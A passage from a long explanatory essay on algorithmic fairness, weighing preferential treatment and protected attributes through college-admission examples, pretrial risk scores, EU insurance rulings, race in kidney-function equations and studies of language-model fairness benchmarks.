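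A harder objection is that Ann loses her place to Dev even though she excluded nobody. A common reply is that she had a right only to fair consideration, not to the place itself, and that innocent people often help to pay their institutions' debts. Taxpayers, for example, fund compensation for wrongs that a government committed before they were born. But taxpayers share that cost, whereas Ann bears nearly all of the burden of repair. The college could reduce this unfairness by adding a third place for Dev, which would spread the cost over everyone who funds the college. If it can't add a place, the burden on Ann seems to count morally against repair, and supporters have to show that the reasons for repair outweigh it.

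### Integration and desert

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends preference as a way to integrate groups, an argument that does not depend on anyone's guilt. When groups live, study and work apart, members of the disadvantaged group miss out on contacts and information, and people in powerful positions know little about their lives. Selective colleges train many of those powerful people, so preference can help end the separation if it brings more members of Q into these colleges. Ending the separation also benefits people who never apply to college.

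On this view, Dev contributes something the college needs as well as receiving compensation, so belonging to Q can count towards his worthiness much as a talent would. The argument is weaker where the preference doesn't bring groups into contact, so it would support a bonus for college places or police jobs more than one for mortgages.

Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defend a rival ideal. They distinguish three policies:

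- Formal equality of opportunity gives the position to the most qualified applicant, judged by appropriate qualifications.
- Substantive equality of opportunity keeps that rule but also tries to give everyone the same chance to become qualified.
- Equality of outcome aims for similar results across groups even if their members' qualifications differ.

Poe and El Mestari accept outreach and training as ways to achieve the second policy, but see preference in the final selection as a shortcut to the third. A defender of desert could also object to such a preference on the grounds that Ann earned her 77 points and a fair selection should reward what people have earned.

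The objection that a bonus ignores what applicants deserve is weaker than it first appears, because Ann's score predicts how she will do and reflects her talent and upbringing as well as her work. The college also decides what it is selecting for. If it wants to train doctors for a region where most patients belong to Q, Dev's familiarity with the region may be a qualification. But a college could once have used the same argument to exclude Q, claiming, like the restaurant owner with racist customers, that this suited its purposes. Supporters of integration therefore need a moral reason why only some purposes may count.

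### Classifying people, or keeping them down

American lawyers argue about preferential treatment in terms of two principles. Under anti-classification, a decision must not sort people by a protected attribute, whatever the purpose. Under anti-subordination, a decision must not keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position, even if avoiding this requires considering group membership.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss gave the classic argument for the second principle in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). In outline:

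1. Some social groups have long occupied the lowest positions in society and lack the political power to change this.
2. What makes racial exclusion especially wrong is that it worsens or prolongs such a group's position.
3. Preference for such a group does not do this to anyone, since the people who lose places do not belong to a group in that position.
4. Therefore, the reason for condemning racial exclusion does not apply to the preference.

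If Fiss is right, Dev's bonus is not wrong in the way a "no members of Q" rule is. That removes an objection to preference, but it does not show that the college ought to adopt it. To show that, one must also argue that a neutral rule would itself prolong Q's position.

Supporters of anti-classification can reject the second premise. They may think exclusion is wrong because it judges an individual by her group, and that judging Ann by her group wrongs her as it would have wronged Dev. They can also grant that preference is sometimes harmless and still want a firm rule, because officials who may classify people for good purposes will sometimes do so for bad ones, and because groups will compete for preference. The second argument is more persuasive, since many "benevolent" rules have held people back, such as laws that kept women out of well-paid night work for their own protection. But a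 rule with no exceptions would prevent the college from using ethnicity even to calculate the no-effects scores.

The dispute remains if a college uses a substitute for the attribute, such as a bonus for applicants from postcodes where many members of Q live. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), a legal analysis, warns that American courts could treat such proxies as the attribute itself. It also reports that methods which avoid the attribute rarely achieve the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. The postcode bonus, for instance, would miss members of Q who live elsewhere and help members of P who live in those postcodes.

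### Lower risk scores for black defendants

In the philosophical paper *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Zhang argues for preferential treatment in pretrial detention decisions, where mistakes can put people in jail. American judges use tools such as COMPAS to help make these decisions. Zhang starts from Anderson's idea of relational equality, that a society is equal when its members can relate to one another as equals. This requires that people have basic goods such as food, education, work and a voice in politics, but not that they have equal incomes.

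1. Detention before trial damages these goods. It can cost people their jobs, push them to plead guilty, stop them from voting and mark them as criminals.
2. Where many residents are already in prison, each further detention also harms the neighbours, by weakening families, churches and the networks through which people find work.
3. In the United States, such neighbourhoods are disproportionately black.
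4. Even a tool with equal error rates therefore does more damage to the equality of black Americans.
5. So, if courts use these tools, the fairest version would give black defendants slightly lower risk scores than white defendants with the same record.

Zhang would want the lower scores even if the arrest data were perfect, so her argument does not depend on correcting for biased policing. If the tool could predict every crime, she would still release some black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes. This makes her proposal a clear case of PA-focus.

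One objection is that more of the people released will commit crimes, often against their own neighbours. Zhang replies that detention may itself increase crime. In one study she cites, low- and moderate-risk defendants who spent even a few days in jail were more likely to offend later. She adds that most offences before trial are not violent, and that in Washington, DC, only 1% of released defendants committed a violent one.

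Both replies have weaknesses. If short detentions increase crime, courts have a reason to release low-risk white defendants too. The 1% figure describes people the courts already chose to release, and the additional people Zhang's proposal would release have higher risk scores than many of them. Zhang accepts that her argument would fail if crime rose enough to make residents substantially less safe, and she leaves the balance between fairness and safety to local democratic decisions.

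Her second premise also concerns places more than race. It supports leniency towards a white defendant from a neighbourhood with a high incarceration rate, and gives little reason for leniency towards a black defendant from a neighbourhood with a low one. Zhang partly concedes this when she writes that the details should depend on each city's incarceration rates and might favour other communities. But her point about stigma applies to black Americans wherever they live, so a rule that combines race and neighbourhood might fit her argument best.

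### Does preference reach the right people?

Critics often complain that the benefits of preference go to the most fortunate members of a disadvantaged group. If Cara's parents are surgeons and Ben's are unemployed, it seems odd that she gets 3 extra points and he gets none.

*Privilege Scores* shows how much losses can vary within a group. In records of American law students, being black lowered the predicted chance of passing the bar exam by 15 percentage points on average. For the middle 90% of black students, the estimates ranged from a loss of 40 points to a gain of about half a point. A uniform bonus of 15 points would greatly undercompensate some of them and compensate others for a loss they never had. These estimates depend on a simple causal graph, so the true spread could be wider or narrower.

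Attributes such as income and region can also combine. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2020) divides students admitted to one country's universities in 2017 into twelve groups by family income, type of school and region. The most privileged group scored on average more than 60 points higher than the least privileged, on a scale up to 850. A bonus for attending a state school would treat a poor student from a poor region the same as a rich student from a rich one.

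One response is to give preference by class instead of race. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021) notes that some scholars favour this as a race-neutral alternative. It would help Ben if his parents were poor, and it avoids the objection to classifying people by race. But in a country where most poor people belong to P, most of the places would go to P, so it might do little for integration. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues for measuring both people's protected attributes and the social conditions that produce injustice. A college could consider both by giving a larger bonus to members of Q from poor neighbourhoods.

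The strength of the complaint depends on the purpose of the preference. If the purpose is repair, the complaint is serious, because helping people who didn't suffer a loss does not compensate those who did. It matters less if the purpose is integration, because a surgeon's daughter from Q also brings the groups into contact. Some losses also do not depend on wealth. If tutors expect less of every student from Q, her parents' money cannot protect Cara from that.

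### Can preference end a stereotype?

Preference might also harm the people it favours. Other students may assume that every member of Q got in because of the bonus, including Cara, who would have been admitted without it. *The Affirmative Action Myth*, Gryphon's policy paper against racial preferences, also argues that they make minority students afraid of confirming stereotypes, which lowers their grades and their chances of graduating. Defenders reply that the stereotypes are older than the preference, and that people are unlikely to lose them if they never meet a member of Q in a good job.

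In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) built a model in which either side can be right. Two groups of workers are equally able. An employer can promote workers to a skilled job, but only those who have trained will do it well. The employer cannot see who has trained, so it relies on an imperfect test and its beliefs about each worker's group.

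Suppose promotion is worth 10,000 to a worker. Trained workers pass the test half the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result a quarter of the time and otherwise fail. The employer gains 1,000 when it promotes a trained worker and loses 3,000 when it promotes an untrained one.

If the employer believes that 80% of the majority have trained, an unclear result is eight times as likely to come from a trained worker as from an untrained one, so it promotes every majority worker who does not fail. Training then raises a majority worker's chance of promotion from 25% to 100%, which is worth 7,500. If the employer believes that only 40% of the minority have trained, the odds that an unclear result comes from a trained worker are four to three, so it promotes only the minority workers who pass. Training then raises a minority worker's chance from zero to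 50%, which is worth 5,000.

Suppose that in each group 20% of people can train at a cost of 1,000, 20% at 4,000, 40% at 7,000 and 20% at 12,000. Training is then worthwhile for 80% of the majority but only 40% of the minority. Both of the employer's beliefs are accurate, although the groups originally differed only in what the employer believed about them.

Next, the government requires the employer to promote the same share of each group. If the minority is a tenth of the workforce, it is cheaper to promote more of them than to promote fewer of the majority. Two outcomes are possible:

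| | Majority | Minority before the rule | Minority if the stereotype ends | Minority if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the employer promotes | All who pass or are unclear | All who pass | All who pass or are unclear | All who pass or are unclear, and three quarters of those who fail |
| Value of training to a worker | 7,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 1,875 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
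| Share promoted | 85% | 20% | 85% | 85% |

In the last column, the employer doubts that enough minority workers have trained, so it fills its quota with people who failed the test. Minority workers notice that they will probably get the job without training, so fewer of them train. This makes the employer's low opinion even more accurate. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium, where "equilibrium" means that nobody has a reason to change what they do.

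Whether this can happen depends on how strongly a lower standard discourages training. If lowering the standard always increases the share of a group that the employer promotes, even after workers adjust their training, then only one standard can produce any given promotion rate. A rule requiring equal promotion rates then forces the employer to use the same standard for both groups, so both train equally and the stereotype ends.

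If leniency sometimes reduces r, two standards can produce the same rate, and the minority can get stuck with the lower one. The example has this problem. If the employer starts from the majority's standard and also promotes a tenth of those who fail, training is worth only 6,750, the share who train falls from 80% to 40%, and the share promoted falls from 85% to about 60%. In such cases, the stereotype ends if the employer first applies the majority's standard to the minority and waits for workers to respond, but it can persist if the employer lowers the standard at once to meet the quota.

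A college or employer that uses demographic parity imposes the same kind of rule as the government in the model. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* mentions patronisation as a possible result of algorithmic fairness methods. One way to reduce the risk of patronisation is to apply the preference before the final selection, for example by making training cheaper for the minority, which would increase the number of qualified workers without weakening the incentive to qualify. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) also favours a temporary measure, and argues that checking each decision for fairness often cannot break a self-perpetuating cycle.

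The model leaves out competition among workers for a limited number of jobs. In *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Cotton, Hickman and Price model people of differing ability who compete for places, and study how preferential treatment changes the distribution of effort. A bonus could have opposite effects on two members of the same group. Dev might study harder because a place is now within reach, while Cara might study less because hers is safe.

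### When preferences began and ended

The US Supreme Court ruled against race-based preferences in college admissions in 2023. In the first class the Massachusetts Institute of Technology admitted afterwards, 5% of students were black, down from about 13% in the preceding years. Those students entered in 2024, so it is too early to learn how the change affects careers, and older changes are more informative.

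In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller tested what happens when a preference is temporary. American companies with large federal contracts had to try to employ more minority workers. Miller compared workplaces that came under this rule, or left it, at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the black share of its employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. The share kept growing after the rule no longer applied.

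This is hard to reconcile with a patronising equilibrium. An employer that had hired or promoted unqualified people only to satisfy the government should have stopped once it was free to. Miller explains the finding partly by arguing that the rule led employers to improve how they screen applicants. In Coate and Loury's model, a more accurate test also gives workers a stronger reason to train. However, the federal rule was based on efforts and goals, not a strict quota, so the result may not hold for a college or company that must reach a fixed percentage.

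California banned racial preferences at its public universities from 1998. Zachary Bleemer studied the effects in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022). He linked the records of everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages, then compared how outcomes changed for black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with how they changed for other applicants.

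After the ban, applicants from these minorities went to less selective colleges, and fewer of them completed degrees. The ban lowered their annual wages between ages 24 and 34 by about 5%, almost entirely because of losses among Hispanic applicants. It also deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying.

These results are evidence against Gryphon's claim about graduation. If preference had placed students in colleges where they were likely to fail, ending it should have helped such students finish their degrees. However, the estimates assume that the gap between the two sets of applicants would have stayed the same without the ban. They also cover only the groups that lost the preference, so they do not show whether those groups' gains had been large enough to justify the disadvantage to applicants like Ann.

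## Using a protected attribute to predict more accurately

Many decision systems use a protected attribute only because it makes their predictions more accurate. For example, a score that predicts reoffending may use sex because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A court can use such a score without wanting to favour women, unlike a college that gives extra points to members of ethnic group Q because it wants to favour them, so this is not PA-focus. But comparing a man and a woman by their scores means comparing them partly by sex, so it is not PA-neutrality either.

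*What Is Fairness?* uses π for a person's actual probability of the outcome, which the score is meant to estimate. Under the strong reading of neutrality, the score would instead estimate ψ, which removes every effect of sex, including women's lower risk.

### Women with an average risk score

A model that ignores sex predicts an average over men and women. For people with features x,

P(reoffends | x) = P(man | x) × P(reoffends | x, man) + P(woman | x) × P(reoffends | x, woman)

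Suppose 150 men and 50 women have the same record, and 90 of the men (60%) and 20 of the women (40%) would reoffend. A sex-blind model predicts a 55% chance of reoffending for everyone. That is 5 points too low for the men and 15 too high for the women, because the average is closer to the larger group's rate. A court that detains everyone with a score above 50% would detain all 50 women, but it would release them if the score took sex into account.

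Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found this pattern in *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), which covered 14,310 federal offenders in the United States. The score they studied predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but it overestimated the probability of a new arrest for women.

In the best-known court case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the sentencing judge had cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis argued, among other things, that the tool took sex into account and that he had a right not to be sentenced on that basis. Because the company kept its method secret, the parties disagreed about how the tool used sex. Loomis thought it treated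 being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. It reasoned that a tool that does not distinguish between men and women will misclassify both, so using sex promotes accuracy and serves no discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex.

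The court was right that a sex-blind score is inaccurate for both groups, but a man in the example would still prefer it because it puts him at 55% instead of 60%. Women can fairly object that the blind score is inaccurate, but that doesn't show that men have no complaint against a score that uses sex.

Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976) in support. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with figures showing that 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women were arrested for drunk driving. The US Supreme Court struck the law down because a 2% arrest rate was a poor reason to restrict all young men, even though they were eleven times as likely as young women to be arrested. That case concerned the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but Loomis had relied only on due process, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether the same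 reasoning applied to risk scores.

### The price of car insurance

European insurers used to charge young women less than young men for car insurance because they had fewer and cheaper accidents. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but let member states exempt insurers that had accurate data showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

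New Law Journal's *Court rules gender-based insurance premiums are unlawful* (2011) interprets the judgment to mean that insurers may not consider sex even when reliable statistics support a difference in premiums. JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that the insurers' federation objected that its members' prices rested on solid actuarial evidence.

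The court's own reason was narrower than this suggests. In the judgment, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court accepted that legislators could introduce equal premiums gradually, since prices based on sex were widespread. It objected to the exemption because it had no end date and so could have defeated the directive's purpose indefinitely.

Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, argued more generally that insurers use sex as a substitute for factors like diet, smoking and stress at work, which affect how long people live but are harder to measure. She thought using race this way was plainly unacceptable and saw no reason to treat sex differently.

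The ruling was expected to leave some women and some men worse off. Research for British insurers predicted that premiums for young women drivers could rise by 25%. According to *Insurance*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, men were expected to lose on annuities, which pay a yearly income until death. Insurers had paid men more each year because men die younger, and equal rates would probably reduce men's payments.

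Insurers could still use age, because the directive covered only sex. A more plausible explanation for treating age and sex differently is that young drivers can expect to outgrow the higher price. The quality of the generalisation is a weaker explanation, since being 20 is also a rough proxy for inexperience and recklessness.

Removing sex from the formula also left proxies for it in place. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied British car insurance quotes from before and after the ruling. He found signs that insurers had begun to charge young people in mostly male occupations more than those in mostly female ones. A male dental nurse might therefore benefit from the ruling, while a female plasterer could pay more because of her male colleagues' accidents.

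### Race in kidney tests

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The standard equation of 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for black patients. Its developers had found that black participants in their studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

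The multiplier could delay a transplant. An American patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time when estimated kidney function falls to 20, on a scale where a healthy young adult scores around 100. If the equation gave 19 before the adjustment for race, a white patient would qualify, but a black patient with the same blood test result would get 22 and have to wait until the disease got worse.

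In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that doesn't use race. Lesley Inker and colleagues had developed the equation and compared its estimates with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The table shows the median error, where a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

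| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 equation without the race multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 equation, fitted again without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation would have produced the largest error. Refitting divided the error between the groups, so the new equation underestimates black patients' kidney function and overestimates everyone else's. As a result, a black patient may get a diagnosis or a place on the waiting list sooner, but may also receive too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Doctors may miss early disease in other patients.

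The new equation quickly affected transplants. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to find black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and restore the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 of them had regained an average of two years.

The generalisation behind the multiplier also did not hold for everyone to whom doctors applied it. It described the black Americans in the original studies, but doctors used the multiplier for anyone they classed as black. When Justine Bukabau and colleagues tested it in 2019 on 494 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast, it did not improve the estimates.

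The 2021 equation still uses sex, which has attracted much less criticism than using race did. One reason is that women have less muscle on average, which plausibly links sex to creatinine, while the evidence for a similar physical link with race was weak. A test that depends less on muscle is a better solution for both attributes. Inker and colleagues found that adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, made the race-free estimates more accurate and brought the errors for the two racial groups closer together.

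### Kleinberg's argument for race-aware prediction

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan made an early case for using race in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). They argue that even a college that wants to admit more black students should start from the most accurate prediction available:

1. A college that cares only about results wants the applicants who will do best.
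2. A college that also cares about its share of black students still wants the best applicants within each group.
3. Race can improve the ranking within a group, because the same feature may predict success differently for black and white applicants.
4. So both colleges should predict with race, and the second should pursue its aim through separate cut-offs.

The third step is the least obvious, since everyone within a group has the same race. Suppose coaching has inflated test scores in group P, so that an extra test point predicts 0.2 extra points in the final result for P but 0.6 for Q. An extra point in school grades predicts 0.5 for both. If three quarters of applicants belong to P, a blind model might give test points a weight of about 0.3. Now suppose one applicant from Q is 10 points ahead of another on the test but 8 behind in grades. She should finish 2 points ahead (6 − 4), but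 the blind model puts her 1 point behind (3 − 4). If the college has one place for a member of Q, it will choose the applicant who should do worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this on a national survey that followed American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. They predicted college grades from school records and test scores, with and without race. For any given share of black students, the predictor that used race selected a class with better college grades.

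This is a strong argument against the idea that blindness always helps the disadvantaged group, and Nilforoshan and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about separate cut-offs. However, it depends on college grades being the right target and on the college being allowed to set a different cut-off for each group. If the college has to use a single cut-off, a more accurate prediction could also reduce the number of black students it admits.

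More recent evidence comes mostly from medicine. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), by Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson, examines predictions of bowel cancer using the records of 77,836 adults. A family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for black participants, probably because their records were less reliable. A model without race underestimated their risk. Including race made the predictions more accurate and placed more black participants in the group that would get priority for screening.

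The gain may still be small in practice. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Madison Coots and colleagues examined heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Models without race gave inaccurate risk estimates for whole groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision with or without it. Most of the others were close to the cut-off, where treatment does little good or harm on balance. Race mattered more when there were too few places for everyone who might benefit, as in college admissions.

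### Testing language models

Language models also answer questions about groups, and they can get these wrong by failing to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. So they wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, in eight sets of 2,000. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. One question asks which group a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director. The right answer is Reform Jews, because American law allows this exception.

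They use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of cases in the first half in which the model picks the right group. Context awareness is the number of those correct distinctions divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model wrongly makes in the second half. A model that correctly distinguishes in 600 of 1,000 cases in the first half and wrongly distinguishes in 200 cases in the second scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on context awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

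In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better context awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, some models correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but changed their answer to neither sex after being told to avoid bias.

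Newer models still have this problem. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a sample of the questions in 22 formats, varying details such as whether the answers were labeled with letters or numbers. The table gives the lowest and highest difference awareness of two of the models across these formats.

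| Subject of the questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious make-up of countries | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Who is over-represented in an occupation | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Unequal treatment that US law allows | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Religious persecution and asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Which assumption is more harmful | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
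| Whom to help into an occupation | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

A gap of a few points between two models means little, because changing the format alone can reverse it. The first four sets concern facts, so a low score may reflect gaps in factual knowledge, for example about the religious make-up of Togo.

The last four sets concern values, and a low score on them may reflect disagreement rather than error. In the set on occupations, saying that nobody needs extra help where black Americans are under-represented counts as a mistake, but a supporter of anti-classification would give that answer deliberately. This set tests for PA-focus, whereas the legal set tests whether a model knows when the law permits a distinction. Wang and colleagues accept that people can contest the values in their questions, and advise against averaging scores across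 the sets.

Researchers disagree about why models do badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. In 28 of 40 cases on the four sets about values, this gave the highest difference awareness of the five methods they compared.

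But the models often achieved this by distinguishing too much. GPT-5.6 Luna treated group membership as relevant in 97% of the occupation questions, when the right figure was 50%. Its difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, while its accuracy over the whole set fell from 60% to 52%. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar excess when they asked Llama-3-8B only whether a question required recognising group differences. It answered yes to 89% of questions, when yes was correct for half. The evidence suggests that these models can be pushed towards either answer, but gives much less support to the idea that they can identify which one a case requires.

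Pan and colleagues used training to raise Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 39% to 69%. Nearly all of the gain came from teaching the model when to treat groups alike. The first stage of training also made some of the model's explanations more harmful. Their example is a Catholic diocese that wants a Catholic to direct religious education. A model may correctly say that this is allowed, but justify it by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A further round of training removed 73% of the cases in which explanations had become worse.

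But someone has to label the training examples. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) took about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in the race or sex they mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether this difference should change the answer. They then trained a model to give equally good answers to both requests where it should not. They describe the labels as contestable value judgements, and decided not to publish their scoring rules, to avoid presenting them as the truth.

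### Does protection forbid true generalisations?

One view is that protection must still apply when using a protected attribute makes predictions more accurate, since protection matters mainly when the attribute is informative. Supporters of this view still need to explain what is wrong with relying on a real correlation.

The usual explanation is that people should be judged as individuals. A careful young man pays for accidents that other young men cause. But a careful 20-year-old woman also pays for other people's accidents when insurers use age, and every statistical prediction judges people partly by what others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder view, in which generalisations about sex or race are fair if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set her apart. An insurer could then charge young men more at first, as long as it lowered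 the price for any who had driven safely for a few years.

Hellman's idea of compounding injustice is a better explanation. Some generalisations are true only because of past exclusion, and relying on them adds to the original injustice. This is a good reason to forbid lenders from using race. It gives young male drivers much less protection, since their higher accident rate isn't the result of past exclusion.

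Frederick Schauer and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offer a reason that does cover them: equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences. Insurance exists to share risks, and a society can decide that men and women should share the risk of accidents or of a long life.

The other answer is that protecting an attribute means forbidding contempt and prejudice, and that an accurate prediction for a legitimate purpose involves neither. Benjamin Eva argues that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, and that each group's average score should match its base rate. The sex-blind court fails this test because it gives men and women the same average score of 55% when their base rates are 60% and 40%. On this view, the court is unfair to the women it detains, even though it ignores their sex.

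Each answer seems right for some of these cases, because the harm from ignoring a true generalisation varies so much. In insurance, the harm is a moderate sum of money spread over millions of customers. In the detention example, 50 women go to jail because men with similar records reoffend more often, which is much harder to justify as a way of sharing risk. In medicine, the patient usually wants an accurate estimate too, so a ban on using race or sex can harm the person it is supposed to protect.

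The conflict disappears if a decision-maker can measure what the attribute stands in for. Once P(outcome | x, a) = P(outcome | x), ignoring the attribute doesn't make predictions less accurate. Measuring cystatin C brings kidney tests closer to that point, and a device that records speed and braking could do the same for car insurance. An insurer that could cheaply install one has little justification for charging by sex, even if its statistics are correct. Courts have no comparable measurement for the risk that someone will reoffend, so they still have to choose between a score that overstates women's risk and one that counts being male against a defendant.

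## Where correction ends and preference begins

A risk assessment that takes sex into account gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same record. People can describe this as correcting an error about her or as treating her better than him, depending on what they think her score should have been. The same ambiguity affects PA-neutrality and PA-focus, which have different aims but can lead to identical decisions.

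### The same 8 points

In the earlier college example, the real predictions were 77 for Ann and 74 for Ben, from group P, and 70 for Cara and 67 for Dev, from group Q. If the college adds 8 points to the prediction of everyone in Q, Cara has 78 and Dev has 75, the same scores they would get if the college removed every effect of ethnicity. The 8 points are therefore a bonus for belonging to Q if the baseline is the real predictions, but not if it is the no-effects scores.

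A quota that reserves one place for each group also admits Ann and Cara, who have the best predictions in P and Q respectively. The strong reading of neutrality admits the same two people because they have the highest no-effects scores.

To say how much of the 8 points is a preference, one needs a baseline, meaning the score Cara should have if nobody favours or penalises her. Each kind of neutrality provides a different one:

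| Baseline | Cara's score | Points that correct | Points that prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prediction | 70 | 0 | 8 |
| No direct effect | 73 | 3 | 5 |
| No unfair paths | 76 | 6 | 2 |
| No effects | 78 | 8 | 0 |

The policies still differ, because they would give different results if the facts changed. If Q's schools improved and the tutors began to treat everyone alike, the correction would shrink to zero, but a fixed bonus would stay at 8. If Dev had scored 65 on the entrance exam instead of 60, his no-effects score would be 77.5, and the correction would admit him and Cara, while the quota would still admit Ann. The equivalence also requires that ethnicity lower everyone's score in Q by the same amount. If it lowered Cara's by 12 points and Dev's by 4, a flat 8 would be too little for her and too much for him.

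A college can therefore give some evidence that it is correcting scores by committing in advance to a rule that adjusts them according to the size of the effect. This would not show that the college ought to remove the effect, and people with different baselines will continue to disagree about whether it should.

### Two assumptions about what records show

Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from different assumptions about records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's potential, from the measurements it has, such as grades. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. Nobody can observe the construct space, so a decision-maker has to make assumptions about it.

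One assumption is "what you see is what you get". It holds that the records preserve the differences between people, so that for any two applicants

|true difference − recorded difference| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. The other is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. A large gap between their records then comes from the way someone measured them.

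Friedler and colleagues prove that these assumptions justify different methods. If records are accurate, a college is fair when it gives similar decisions to applicants with similar records, and equalising the groups' results would be unfair. If the groups are equal but distorted records make them look different, equalising the results avoids discrimination, while a rule that follows the records passes the distortion on to the applicants.

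Both assumptions can also be false. Members of Q score 10 points lower than members of P in the entrance exam, and this gap is the sum of two parts:

recorded gap = real gap in ability + gap that the exam adds

The real gap could be 10, with an accurate exam. It could also be 0, with the exam producing the whole difference, or 4, with the exam adding the other 6. More exam scores would give a more precise estimate of the total, but they would not show how much of it is real.

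Final results could help show whether the exam understated the ability of members of Q, since they would then do better on the course than their exam scores suggest. But this works only if the final results are fair, and the tutors who mark them may be biased too. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same difficulty with arrest records, since unequal policing can raise one group's recorded rate of reoffending even if its true rate is no higher.

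"We're all equal" also has two meanings. Friedler and colleagues let a college adopt it either as a belief that the groups are equally able, or as a decision to treat them as equal because bad schools and other factors outside the applicants' control explain the gap. They combine the two because the mathematics is the same. This seems a mistake if the aim is to decide what to do about the gap, because evidence about the exam could refute the belief but not the decision.

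Weerts and colleagues use a framework by Hertweck and co-authors that distinguishes the two by adding a third level, people's innate potential. A bad school prevents Cara from turning her potential into ability, while a biased exam fails to record ability she has. The FiND world removes both kinds of disadvantage. Leininger and colleagues point out that this world has the same statistical consequence as "we're all equal", since the outcome no longer depends on the group. But a college can use the FiND world while believing that Q's members are less well prepared today.

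### When cost stands in for illness

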